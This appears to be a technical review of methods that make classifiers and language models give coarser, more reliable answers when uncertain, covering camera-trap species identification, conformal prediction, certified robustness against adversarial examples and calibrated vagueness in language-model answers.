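An ordinary classifier divides its confidence among the classes it was trained on, even when the right one is missing. When shown a junco, a small songbird absent from its training data, it must assign confidences that sum to 1 to other animals and objects. If it spreads its confidence over many birds, no species passes the threshold and the classifier correctly answers "bird". If it assigns most of its confidence to one similar species, it answers with that species instead of retreating to "bird".

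Most software for detecting unfamiliar inputs only flags them. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) contrasts this with assigning each unknown input to the most appropriate internal node of a hierarchy. It also notes that methods for making errors in a hierarchy less severe usually assume that every test image belongs to a known class. Good results on known classes may therefore be weak evidence of how well these methods handle new ones.

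Chen and colleagues removed 17 of 100 ImageNet classes from training to test how a classifier handles new classes. They counted an answer for a removed class as correct only if it was the closest ancestor left in the class tree. Their classifier follows the path from the root towards its most likely leaf and stops when its confidence falls below a threshold. It placed 73 percent of images from the removed classes correctly and identified the exact leaf for 74 percent of images from the remaining classes.

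Without the threshold, the classifier named the right leaf for about 83 percent of the known images. Adding the threshold lowered this share, and much of the drop came from answers that were one level too vague, which this measure counts as errors. The average distance in the tree between the answer and the truth hardly changed.

The result for unknown classes is less impressive than it looks, because 15 of the 17 were removed from training along with whole branches, which made the right answer a broad one. Only two were single classes whose close relatives remained in training, like a newly found species in a familiar genus. Most errors on unknown images were too specific, with the classifier reaching the right ancestor and then naming a known class below it.

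A second test, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, shows why. The classifier was more confident on a known image than on an unknown one 82 percent of the time when the unknown class came from a large missing branch, but only 73 percent of the time when it had close relatives in training (guessing would give 50 percent). The classifier therefore retreats to the parent class least often for close relatives of known classes, where retreating works best.

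*ProHOC* (2025) represents missing classes by giving every internal node an extra child for inputs that belong to that node but to none of the known classes below it. It then picks the node with the smallest expected distance from the truth. Suppose a1 has a probability of 0.30, a2 has 0.15, "some other A" has 0.40 and the b leaves share 0.15. The expected distance is 0.9 steps for the answer A, 1.3 for a1 and 1.6 for the root, so A is the best answer. Without the extra child, the 0.40 would have to go to known classes. If a1 received all of it, a1 would have 0.70 and would be the best answer.

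A model can also place an unfamiliar animal in the wrong part of the taxonomic tree. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, on 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species that live in Colombia. For species near the bottom tenth by number of public photographs, predicted accuracy was 41 percent among mammals and between 6 and 12 percent in most other groups. Wrong answers often fell in a different class, such as reptiles instead of fishes. The prompt required a family, genus and species every time, so the test does not show how well the model would have chosen a coarser answer. But if a model mistakes a fish for a reptile, even "reptile" is wrong, and only something as broad as "vertebrate" would be right.

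### SpeciesNet in the field

Google's *SpeciesNet* has put coarsening into everyday use. It identifies animals in camera-trap photographs and chooses among more than 2,000 labels, which include broader groups such as the cat family. After setting aside people, vehicles and empty photographs, it works as follows:

1. If the likeliest species does not occur in the country where the camera stands, move up to a broader group that does.
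2. If no species has a good enough score, move up to the first ancestor that has one. Google calls this "rollup".
3. If that fails but a separate detector is reasonably sure that the photograph shows an animal, answer "animal".
4. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

The location rule uses information that is not in the image. It can show that "kangaroo" is the wrong label for an animal in an English wood, but not what the animal is. Moving up to "mammal" is right if the animal is a deer but wrong if it is a pheasant.

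*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet names a species 83 percent of the time and that 94.5 percent of those answers are correct. For users who need a species, retreating to broader answers keeps wrong species names to fewer than 5 in 100 animals. The paper gives no accuracy for the broader answers, so these figures don't show whether those answers are reliable.

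The broader answers can also be vaguer than necessary. *Hierarchical Re-Classification* (Markoff and Galaktionovs, 2025) reports that SpeciesNet labelled 2,862 of 15,031 detections in photographs from a lion conservation project only as "animal". That label is nearly always right, but it adds nothing to what the detector already established. Markoff and Galaktionovs, who run a company that sells camera-trap software, compared the uncertain images with confidently identified ones from the same project. They were then able to give 341 of the "animal" images a narrower label, with 98 percent accuracy. They also picked out another 761 birds from the "animal" and "blank" images, though most of the "animal" labels stayed as they were.

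### When the data change

Classifiers often become less accurate when used in a new place. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024), which describes SpeciesNet, lists this among the general weaknesses of such tools. In 2020, *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms for identification* reported that a model for 58 North American species was 96.8 percent accurate on data like its training data and between 36 and 91 percent accurate on outside collections. The accuracy of a second model, which only classified photographs as containing an animal or not, fell from 97.3 percent to between 91 and 94 percent on other continents. This suggests that very coarse answers lose less accuracy in new places than specific ones, although the two models were trained separately and may have been tested on different outside collections.

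A guarantee from conformal prediction can fail when the mix of images changes, even if the classifier is as accurate as before on every kind of image. Suppose someone sets a threshold for 90 percent accuracy at a site where 70 percent of the photographs are taken by day and 30 percent at night. The coarsened answers are wrong for 4 percent of the day photographs and 24 percent of the night ones, or 10 percent overall. At a new site the proportions are reversed, and the same threshold gives an error rate of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 24 = 18 percent. The new photographs are not exchangeable with the calibration set because they are much more likely to have been taken at night.

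Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for such a change in the mix. It weights each calibration example by its kind's share of the new data divided by that kind's share of the calibration data. Here a night photograph gets a weight of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and a day photograph gets 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The method then sets the threshold from the weighted scores, with an allowance for the weight of the new example. The threshold rises and the answers get coarser, which brings the error rate at the new site back to 10 percent.

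A drawback of the correction is that a few heavily weighted examples now determine the cutoff. By a standard formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted calibration photographs are equivalent to only about 570 unweighted ones. Someone must also know or estimate the weights, and weighting cannot make up for a calibration set that has no night photographs.

Weighting also assumes that the right answer for an image stays the same, but species can be reclassified. Paez Salamanca describes a porcupine, *Coendou vossi*, that biologists separated from a known group of species in 2025. ChatGPT identified a camera-trap photograph of one by an outdated name, and weighting old examples would only have reinforced that name. The genus, *Coendou*, remained correct.

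Adaptive conformal inference, proposed by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the tolerated error rate after every answer:

next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − error)

The error is 1 if the last answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each wrong answer lowers the tolerated rate by 0.009, which makes later answers coarser, and each right answer raises it by 0.001. If the rate reaches zero, the system gives the root until the rate is positive again. The rate therefore never falls below −γ, and adding up the adjustments shows that after N answers the share of errors can exceed the target by at most (starting rate + γ)/(γN). With a starting rate of 0.1, this limit is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 answers, however the data have changed.

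The method requires prompt feedback on whether each answer was right. Staff who review every photograph can provide it, but it is unavailable for a camera that nobody checks. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a season of answering only with the root label can offset a season of wrong specific answers.

### Unequal effects

Abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In five image and text datasets, abstaining raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the remaining answers for some groups. This happens when a misleading cue makes the model more confident in its errors on a group than in its correct answers, so raising the confidence threshold removes the correct answers first.

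Moving to a coarser answer cannot lower a group's accuracy over all its answers, because a correct answer stays correct when it gets coarser. But it can widen the gap between groups. If a classifier is right 70 percent of the time for each of two groups and always moves up one level, its accuracy could rise to 97 percent for a group whose errors nearly all stay within the correct parent category, but remain at 70 percent for a group whose errors all fall outside it. The scavenger flies and the wasps in the insect study differ in this way.

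Answers can also be less informative for some groups than for others. In the insect study, the model gave an answer at the level of orders for 98 percent of fly images but only 16 percent of earwig images. For the other earwigs it fell back to the top level, where the only choices are "insect" and "arachnid". At that level it was 98.8 percent accurate overall, but it recognised only about one arachnid in six and called the rest insects. This hardly affected the average because insects were so much more common.

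Rare species often matter most for conservation. If an ecologist counts only the answers that name a species, and the rare ones are usually labelled only "mammal" or "animal", the records will show fewer species than the site has. A correct broad answer can also hide the distinction that protection depends on. Paez Salamanca mentions two types of killer whale, resident and Bigg's, which differ in ecology, genetics and conservation status, so "*Orcinus orca*" is correct but leaves out the type, which a manager needs to know.

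It seems to be an open question whether coarsening widens gaps between groups of people, such as patients of different ages. A test would have to compare how specific the predictions are as well as how accurate they are, because a system can be equally accurate for two groups while giving specific diagnoses to one and only broad ones to the other.

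## Does coarsening help against an attacker?

Lookalike species and night photographs can cause a classifier to make mistakes, and an attacker can do so deliberately. The usual method, described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), is to change an image so slightly that it looks the same to a person but the classifier assigns it to an incorrect class. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

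An attacker may try to make the system so confident in a wrong specific answer that it does not retreat to a coarser one. The attacker may also try to move the prediction to the wrong branch of the label hierarchy, which *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls a hierarchical adversarial example. If the system mistakes a car for an oak, retreating to "tree" or "plant" still gives a wrong answer.

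The attacker may also want to make answers too vague to use. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes prediction sets as large as possible. The true label can stay in the set, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out, so checking conformal coverage would not reveal the attack.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can prove that no sufficiently small change to an input will alter the answer. It works with any classifier:

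1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy and count how often each class wins.
3. From the most frequent class's share, calculate a lower bound p on the share it would have with unlimited copies.
4. If p is above one half, convert it into a radius, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent class, and no change smaller than R can alter that result.

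The proof bounds the worst case. A change of size d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, which can lower the winning share from p to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This bound reaches one half when d equals R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the class shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Suppose the classifier labels 45 of 100 noisy copies "car", 40 "truck" and 15 something else. No fine class has a majority, so this formula certifies neither "car" nor "truck". A more general formula also uses the runner-up's share, but even if the true shares were exactly 45 and 40 percent, it would give a radius of only 0.016 with σ = 0.25. "Vehicle" has 85 copies. With 95 percent confidence, its true share is at least 0.78, so the radius is 0.25 × 0.77, or about 0.19. An attacker would reach that radius by changing one pixel value by 49 of its 255 steps, or 100 values by about 5 steps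 each.

The certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so the answer can still be wrong. The noise also makes images harder to classify. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers was right on 67 percent of unaltered images, but provably right on only 49 percent under any change smaller than 0.5.

### A certified level for each pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, used coarsening in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. An earlier method, SegCertify, uses only the finest classes and abstains on pixels where no class wins often enough. Their method, AdaptiveCertify, first chooses a level for each pixel:

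1. Run the model on a few noisy copies, ten in their tuning runs, and average its confidences for the pixel.
2. Measure the gap between the two most likely classes. The smaller the gap, the coarser the level.
3. Run the model on 100 or more fresh noisy copies and replace each predicted class with its ancestor at the chosen level.
4. Certify the most likely ancestor if a statistical test shows that its share is above a set limit, such as 0.75. Otherwise, abstain.

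Step 3 must use fresh copies because reusing the ones that determined the level would bias the test. With σ = 0.25 and a limit of 0.75, every certified pixel gets a radius of 0.17. The test is strict because the chance of even one false certificate in the whole image must stay below 0.001. In a street scene of two million pixels, at least 98 of 100 copies must therefore agree, so the 85 votes for "vehicle" would not be enough.

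Anani and colleagues score each certified and correct pixel by its retained information, and give all other pixels 0. They call the average certified information gain. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, the results were:

| Collection | Classes | Abstention, SegCertify | Abstention, AdaptiveCertify | Information, SegCertify | Information, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 19 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
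| ACDC (streets in bad weather or at night) | 19 | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| PASCAL-Context (mixed scenes) | 59 | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COCO-Stuff (mixed scenes) | 171 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Abstention fell by a fifth to a third, but the information score hardly rose. On COCO-Stuff, another 7 percent of the pixels got a label and the score rose by 0.02, or about 0.3 for each newly labeled pixel. Many of the new labels must therefore be vague or wrong. The benefit was larger with more noise. At σ = 0.5, abstention on COCO-Stuff fell from 45 to 32 percent and the score rose from 0.31 to 0.35.

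The gains in information may be slightly overstated, because Anani and colleagues tuned the gap thresholds on the first 100 test images of each collection, and those images are among the 200 used for these results.

Using one coarser level for all pixels on the two street collections certified more pixels than AdaptiveCertify but gave less information, at every noise level and number of copies tested. AdaptiveCertify chooses a level for each pixel, so it keeps the fine labels where the model is stable. Pixels at the edges of objects are the least stable, and AdaptiveCertify reduced abstention for these pixels on Cityscapes from 19.3 to 13.7 percent.

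The method depends on the model being uncertain between related classes, which is often the case. On PASCAL-Context, a common combination was grass, mountain and sky, which share the parent "nature". But on Cityscapes, the model was also uncertain between "building" and "person", which have only "obstacle" in common.

The certificate applies to the level chosen for the original image, but a deployed system receives only the attacked image and chooses a level for that. An attacker may be able to change the level, or reduce "vehicle" to just over half of the copies, which is too few to pass the test. Within the radius, though, the attacker cannot move the pixel to another branch, because "vehicle" keeps more than half of the copies and any other label that passes must be above or below it in the tree. If the original label was correct, the certificate therefore rules out a wrong branch, but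 the system may still give a vaguer answer or a wrong one within the branch, such as "truck" for a car.

Hierarchical certification appears to have had no direct successor in 2025 or 2026. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels in maps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides a model's possible outputs into clusters and uses bounds on each cluster's probability. This resembles counting copies for "vehicle", but without a label hierarchy.

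### Prediction sets under attack

Split conformal prediction loses its guarantee under attack because an attacked image is not exchangeable with the calibration images. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) attacked prediction sets with a coverage target of 90 percent. Coverage fell to 27 percent on CIFAR-10, 29 percent on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 38 percent on ImageNet.

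To fix this, they average each label's score over noisy copies of the input and apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. A change of size δ can then raise the score by at most δ/σ, so they raise the cutoff by that amount. They found that σ = 2δ works well, which raises the cutoff by 0.5.

If the confidences in the earlier five-class example are averages over noisy copies, the cutoff of 0.85 admits a1 and the three b leaves. Φ⁻¹(0.85) is 1.04, and adding 0.5 gives 1.54, which raises the cutoff to 0.94. Every class with a confidence of at least 0.06 then qualifies, including a2 with 0.10, so the set contains all five classes and rules nothing out.

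*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that later work found the formal guarantee invalid, and that the corrected method often produced trivial sets. The original proof had ignored the error from averaging over a limited number of noisy copies of each image. Later methods accounted for this error with fewer copies. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that early methods needed about 10,000 copies per image to return acceptably small sets, while the method in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) needed about 200.

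Zargarbashi and colleagues use one noisy copy of each image and bound the probability that the whole procedure succeeds, rather than each label's score. If the sets contain the truth with probability c on images with noise of size σ, an attack of size r can lower this to Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ) at worst. To keep 90 percent coverage under attacks half the size of the noise, the user calibrates for Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or 96.3 percent. Processing 5,000 ImageNet images took under three minutes, compared with almost six hours for a method that used 128 copies and gave sets of similar size. However, the same image can get quite different sets on different runs. The guarantee also averages over the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it.

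In one test, a system designed to miss at most 15 percent of pedestrian pixels on average marked every pixel of a street scene that might show a pedestrian. Protecting it against changes of up to 0.06 enlarged the marked area from 19 to 25 percent of the image. Pedestrians filled only 1.6 percent of the image, so the marking was very loose even without the protection.

The same bound should work for a calibrated Climbing threshold, since the bound requires only that an answer be either right or wrong, though Zargarbashi and colleagues did not test this. On ImageNet, Goren and colleagues' calibrated threshold retained 0.76 of the information at a 95 percent target, so calibrating for 96.3 percent would retain less, even before counting the accuracy lost to noise.

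Training the classifier on attacked images might make the prediction sets smaller, but the evidence conflicts. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that two advanced versions of this training improved accuracy under attack but often enlarged the sets. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports smaller sets.

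### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also alter only the confidences and leave every predicted class unchanged, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that tiny changes to the input can make a classifier less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones.

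One of the attacked classifiers had learned to abstain on difficult images. It answered 78 percent of the time, and 0.67 percent of those answers were wrong. Under attack, at the same answer rate, 8.3 percent were wrong. Its error rate over all images, including those it abstained on, was 6.5 percent. That is almost exactly 8.3 percent of 78 percent, so nearly all of its errors were among the answers it gave, and it abstained almost entirely on images it had classified correctly. The attacker must know the right answers or have another model that usually predicts them correctly.

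Threshold rules fail under such an attack in different ways. Climbing starts from the most likely leaf, which the attack leaves in place. Lowering confidence when that leaf is correct only makes the answer vaguer, but raising confidence when it is wrong prevents the retreat that would have corrected the answer. With Max-Coverage, the attack can also move the answer to another branch. In the five-class example, a threshold of 0.4 gives A. Moving 0.06 of confidence from a2 to b3 lowers A to 0.39 and changes the answer to B, although a1 is still the most likely leaf.

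Smoothing offers some protection here too. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) averages the confidence over noisy copies of the image and calculates how far a limited change could have moved that average. If the threshold is 0.9 and the attack is at most half the size of the noise, the average must be at least 0.963 to guarantee that the original image also passed. This prevents an attacker from raising a low confidence past the threshold, but the system retreats more often on ordinary images. It also doesn't help when a wrong answer already had high confidence before the attack.

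A system's operator can also be the attacker. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can train a model to report low confidence for chosen groups while remaining accurate elsewhere, then cite that uncertainty as a reason to turn people away. The operator of a system that coarsens could use the same pretext to give those groups vague answers. The paper's defence is to check for poor calibration. If answers given with 60 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time for one group, the uncertainty is probably artificial.

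### Changes outside the radius

A certificate covers only the changes included in its definition. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The guarantee from randomized smoothing holds whatever the attacker knows about the model, but it assumes the attacker can only change the pixel values by a total smaller than the radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes the standard Gaussian guarantee in these terms.

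The radius of 0.19 for "vehicle" is small by this measure. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour image by 1 percent of the full range changes it by 3.9, about 20 times the radius, though most people would not notice. A sticker that covers 20 × 20 pixels and shifts each value by half the range changes the image by 17. The classifier may still predict "vehicle" in both cases, but the certificate does not guarantee this. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports a considerable gap between certified robustness and the robustness measured in tests, and states that this raises doubts about how useful smoothing is in practice.

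Gendler and colleagues add that their method needs a known limit on the attack and clean test images that are exchangeable with the calibration images. An attacker can also break the guarantee by tampering with the training or calibration data instead of the input. For that case, *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) provides two separate certificates against an attacker who can make a limited number of alterations. One certifies that the attacker cannot remove any class from a prediction set, so the true answer stays in the set if it was there before the attack. The other certifies that the attacker cannot add a class, which would make the set vaguer.

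## Can a language model answer a question less specifically instead of guessing?

A classifier can retreat from "golden retriever" to "dog" by following a predefined tree of labels, but no such tree covers everything a language model might write in free text. The coarser versions of a date are easy to work out, but a poet's name could be replaced by "an Indian poet", "a dramatist" or "a nineteenth-century writer". The right level of detail also depends on the question. "England" is a vague answer to where somebody was born but an exact answer to which country won the 1966 World Cup.

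The system therefore has to find the coarser answer itself. Most methods ask the model the same question several times, since details it has learned tend to recur across answers while made-up details tend to change. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT in December 2023 when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates were wrong but had the right year.

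### Grading answers at several levels

Most tests of factual knowledge compare an answer with a single reference, usually the most specific one, so a correct but vaguer answer, such as "1958" in place of a full date, would count as a mistake. Yona and colleagues proposed GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels"), which gives each question a list of correct answers from specific to vague. It has 12,452 questions about 16 kinds of fact. When the question is who wrote *The Adding Machine*, the accepted answers are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright".

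To build the lists, they took a short description of each answer from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model write the coarser versions. They checked 358 answers by hand and found all of them true. About 6 percent were trivial, such as "a music label" when asked which music label represents a singer, and about 9 percent were in the wrong order.

An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. It also gets an informativeness score of exp(−λ(i − 1)) for a match at level i, where λ sets how quickly the score falls. With λ at 0.5, the scores for the first three levels are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. The score depends on the number of steps, not on how much information each step loses, so moving from a village to its county lowers the score as much as moving from a named playwright to "an American playwright".

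### Returning what the samples share

The same paper introduced Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which has two steps:

1. Ask the model the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Prompt a model to give the most specific answer that is consistent with all the replies, or "IDK" (I don't know) if they have nothing useful in common.

The prompt for the second step gives an example in which the replies to a question about someone's birthplace are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin. A majority vote would return "Hamburg", while DRAG should return "Germany".

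These results are dated, since they come from Google's PaLM 2 models of 2023. DRAG's accuracy was nearly 20 points higher when correct answers at any level of detail counted than when only the most specific ones did. For ordinary decoding, the difference was about 5 points. The 20 points therefore measure how much scoring only the most specific answers understates DRAG's accuracy, not DRAG's advantage over ordinary decoding.

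With the medium-sized PaLM 2, DRAG cut wrong answers from 50 percent of questions to about 36 percent. Prompts that allowed the model to say "IDK" cut them about as much, but the model then refused up to 20 percent of questions, compared with 7 percent under DRAG. DRAG also raised the share of correct but coarse answers from about 5 to 20 percent. These figures imply that fully specific correct answers fell from about 45 to 37 percent, so DRAG made some correct answers less specific. The average informativeness of its answers still rose.

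Accuracy at the most specific level fell steeply for obscure people and places, but DRAG's accuracy stayed roughly constant when correct answers at any level were counted. Yona and colleagues infer that the models know coarser facts about rare subjects. They also note that coarse answers are easier to guess, since a model can infer "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name. Such a guess may well be right, but it is of little use to someone who has already seen the name.

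### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

DRAG's user can make it more cautious by drawing more samples, but cannot ask for a particular accuracy. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add a guarantee by checking the coarser answers against labelled questions. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample 100 answers to the question.
2. Have a language model list the distinct answers, and count how many of the 100 belong to each.
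3. Start a set with the most common answer and add the others one group at a time, those closest in meaning first. This gives a series of nested sets.
4. For each set, have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.
5. Use Learn-Then-Test, the method of testing thresholds described earlier, to choose how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover.

Suppose a model is asked when Brexit happened and answers "2020" 50 times, "2016" 30 times and "2019" 20 times. The first set is {2020}. The second adds 2019 rather than the more common 2016, because 2019 is closer to 2020. A required count of 50 gives "2020", a count of 70 gives "2019 or 2020", and a count of 100 gives "between 2016 and 2020". Adding answers by frequency would have produced "2016 or 2020", which has no natural coarser name.

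In the fourth step, Jiang and colleagues present the set of answers to the model as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. When they presented the answers as facts, the model often ignored the false ones, and its claim no longer described the set. Even with this framing, a claim written for a larger set may not include everything in a smaller one, so a broader setting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They therefore needed Learn-Then-Test, which does not require the risk to fall each time the setting broadens.

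They tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen by its makers to be hard for GPT-4. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, supplied the 100 answers, and the larger GPT-4o wrote the claims. Accuracy rose as the claims covered more of the samples, and on held-out questions it stayed within the guaranteed range, close to the lower edge. But the tolerated error rates ran from 55 to 95 percent, so the method guaranteed only 5 to 45 percent accuracy.

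Jiang and colleagues report that the small model overtook GPT-4o, which scored 38.2 percent on the same collection. The comparison favours the small model because only the small model was allowed to give vague answers. GPT-4o also wrote the small model's claims and may have added knowledge of its own.

The guarantee also held on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches on which the small model starts from a higher accuracy, and accuracy again rose as the claims became broader. On these questions, the same model was also simply prompted to make its own answer less specific, up to a stated level of confidence. It tended to make the same change whatever the level, such as replacing a name with "someone", so its answers were vaguer than necessary when the required confidence was low and too specific when it was high. This is probably because the model had only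 one answer to work from, which doesn't show which details are in doubt, while the full method uses the spread of 100 answers.

Claims in free text can also be hard to use. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the method replaced "Kyiv" with "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". It is unclear which cities that covers, whereas "Ukraine" has a clear meaning. Jiang and colleagues also trained the small model to rewrite single claims directly. It did not change the founding date of the United States at any confidence level shown. At a moderate level, it sensibly changed "born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that the man was born on a day that is not a common birthdate, which gives almost no information about when he was born.

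### Training a model to choose the level

Sampling 20 or 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Ellinger and Groh do the sampling once, before training, and then teach the model to answer at the right level of detail in a single attempt. Their questions ask for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 famous people. For each question, they take 20 samples and, without using the correct answer, choose the most specific value that at least 16 samples share as the training target. If 7 samples say 14 March 1879, 10 give other days in that March and 3 give other months of 1879, then 17 samples agree on the month but only 7 on the day, so the model learns to answer "March 1879". If at least 16 samples contain a usable answer but no value is shared by 16, it learns to say "I don't know".

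The targets differ greatly between models. Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four with 31 billion parameters, had 1,318 targets with an exact day and 105 with "I don't know". LFM2.5, with 1.2 billion parameters, had 89 with an exact day and 748 with "I don't know". A small second set of training examples, given 5 percent of the total weight, covers facts without a ready-made hierarchy. For these, the researchers checked whether, at each level, the model rated the correct answer above 20 wrong ones.

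They score a correct answer by its retained information, a refusal as 0 and an error as −1. In the terms used earlier for the stakes, the penalty c is 1, so a day is worth giving above 50 percent confidence, a year above 65 percent and a century above 85 percent. They compared the trained models with DRAG and with a fixed cap, which cuts every answer back to one level, such as the year. They chose the cap that scored best on the test questions themselves, which makes it a demanding rival. The average scores were:

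| Model and question | Untrained | DRAG | Best fixed cap | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B, dates | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B, places | −0.34 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −0.12 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, dates | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, places | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
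| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The fixed cap shows how often the untrained models answer too specifically. Capping Ministral's dates at the year raised its accuracy from 38.4 to 74.5 percent, so nearly three fifths of the dates it had missed had the right year. Training it instead gave a slightly lower accuracy, 69.5 percent, but twice the score, because the trained model still gave the exact day when its samples had agreed on one.

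Training beat the best cap for the three smaller models on both kinds of question, but three of the six advantages were too small to be statistically conclusive (LFM2.5 and Qwen on dates, Ministral on places). A control experiment with LFM2.5 supports the idea that agreement matters. When Ellinger and Groh trained the model on its own single answers, rewritten in the same style, it did slightly worse than with no training.

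Much of the gain comes from avoiding errors. Ellinger and Groh report scores with and without the penalty for wrong answers, and the difference between them gives the error rate. After training, Ministral's error rate fell from 61 to 10 percent on questions about dates and from 56 to 6 percent on questions about places. But it then gave no answer to about 62 percent of the questions about places, so there it had mainly learned to refuse. When wrong answers are not penalized, all four models score lower on places after training than before.

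### Why training failed for Gemma

Gemma's trained version scored clearly below the fixed cap on dates and made no real difference on places. Its training targets were part of the problem. On questions set aside during development, the date targets scored 0.26 for Gemma and 0.45 for Ministral, a model a tenth of its size. Even if Gemma had reproduced its targets perfectly, it would probably not have reached the cap's score of 0.30. Gemma often gave the same wrong day repeatedly, and the 16-of-20 rule counted that repetition as evidence that it knew the date. After training, 36 percent of its dates were still wrong.

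The loss was larger on other kinds of question. Ellinger and Groh tested the models on relations that they had left out of training, such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married. They preferred a correct answer to a refusal, a refusal to a wrong answer, and the more specific of two correct answers. By their automatic judge, the three smaller models' trained answers won far more often than they lost, for example 39 to 12 percent for Qwen. Gemma's lost by 47 to 14 percent, even though its accuracy had risen:

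| Gemma's answers | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| After training | 36% | 61% | 3% |

The untrained Gemma refused half of these questions, while the trained version refused almost none. The trained version lost 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of them it gave a wrong answer where the original had refused. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the 16-of-20 threshold is the cause, because it lets a model answer even when a fifth of its samples disagree, but they did not retrain with a stricter one. The choice of celebrities for the training data may also have contributed. Gemma knew something about nearly all of them, so only 2 percent of its training targets on them were "I don't know", compared with 22 percent for LFM2.5. Gemma therefore had few examples from which to learn when to refuse a question about an obscure book.

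Telling Gemma to give a broader answer wherever the details were uncertain raised its score on places from 0.19 to 0.33, the best result of any method. The same instruction lowered Ministral's score on places from −0.12 to −0.25.

Some of the smaller models' gains in accuracy come from correct answers that contain almost no information. Ellinger and Groh compared the models with a template that always replies with something like "written by an author". The template is never wrong, and under their preference rule it beat every trained model. About a fifth of the trained Qwen's answers were correct but no more specific than the template. Other answers were still useful. For example, when asked whom the actor Paul Gross married, the untrained Qwen named the wrong woman, while the trained version correctly answered "a Canadian actress and producer".

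On all three collections of new questions, all four trained models coarsened their answers more often where the untrained model had been less confident. The strength of this link varied widely. For Qwen on the left-out relations, the odds of coarsening were 11 times higher for low-confidence answers than for high-confidence ones, while for LFM2.5 on SimpleQA they were only 1.3 times higher.

### Agreement is not truth

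The main objection to all these methods is that a model's samples can agree on a false answer, as Gemma's wrong dates show. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 samples from the untrained Gemma put his birth in 1898. The trained version, which had not seen Urey in training, also answered "1898." It had retreated from a full date to a year, but the samples gave no sign that it needed to retreat further, to "the 1890s," which would have been correct.

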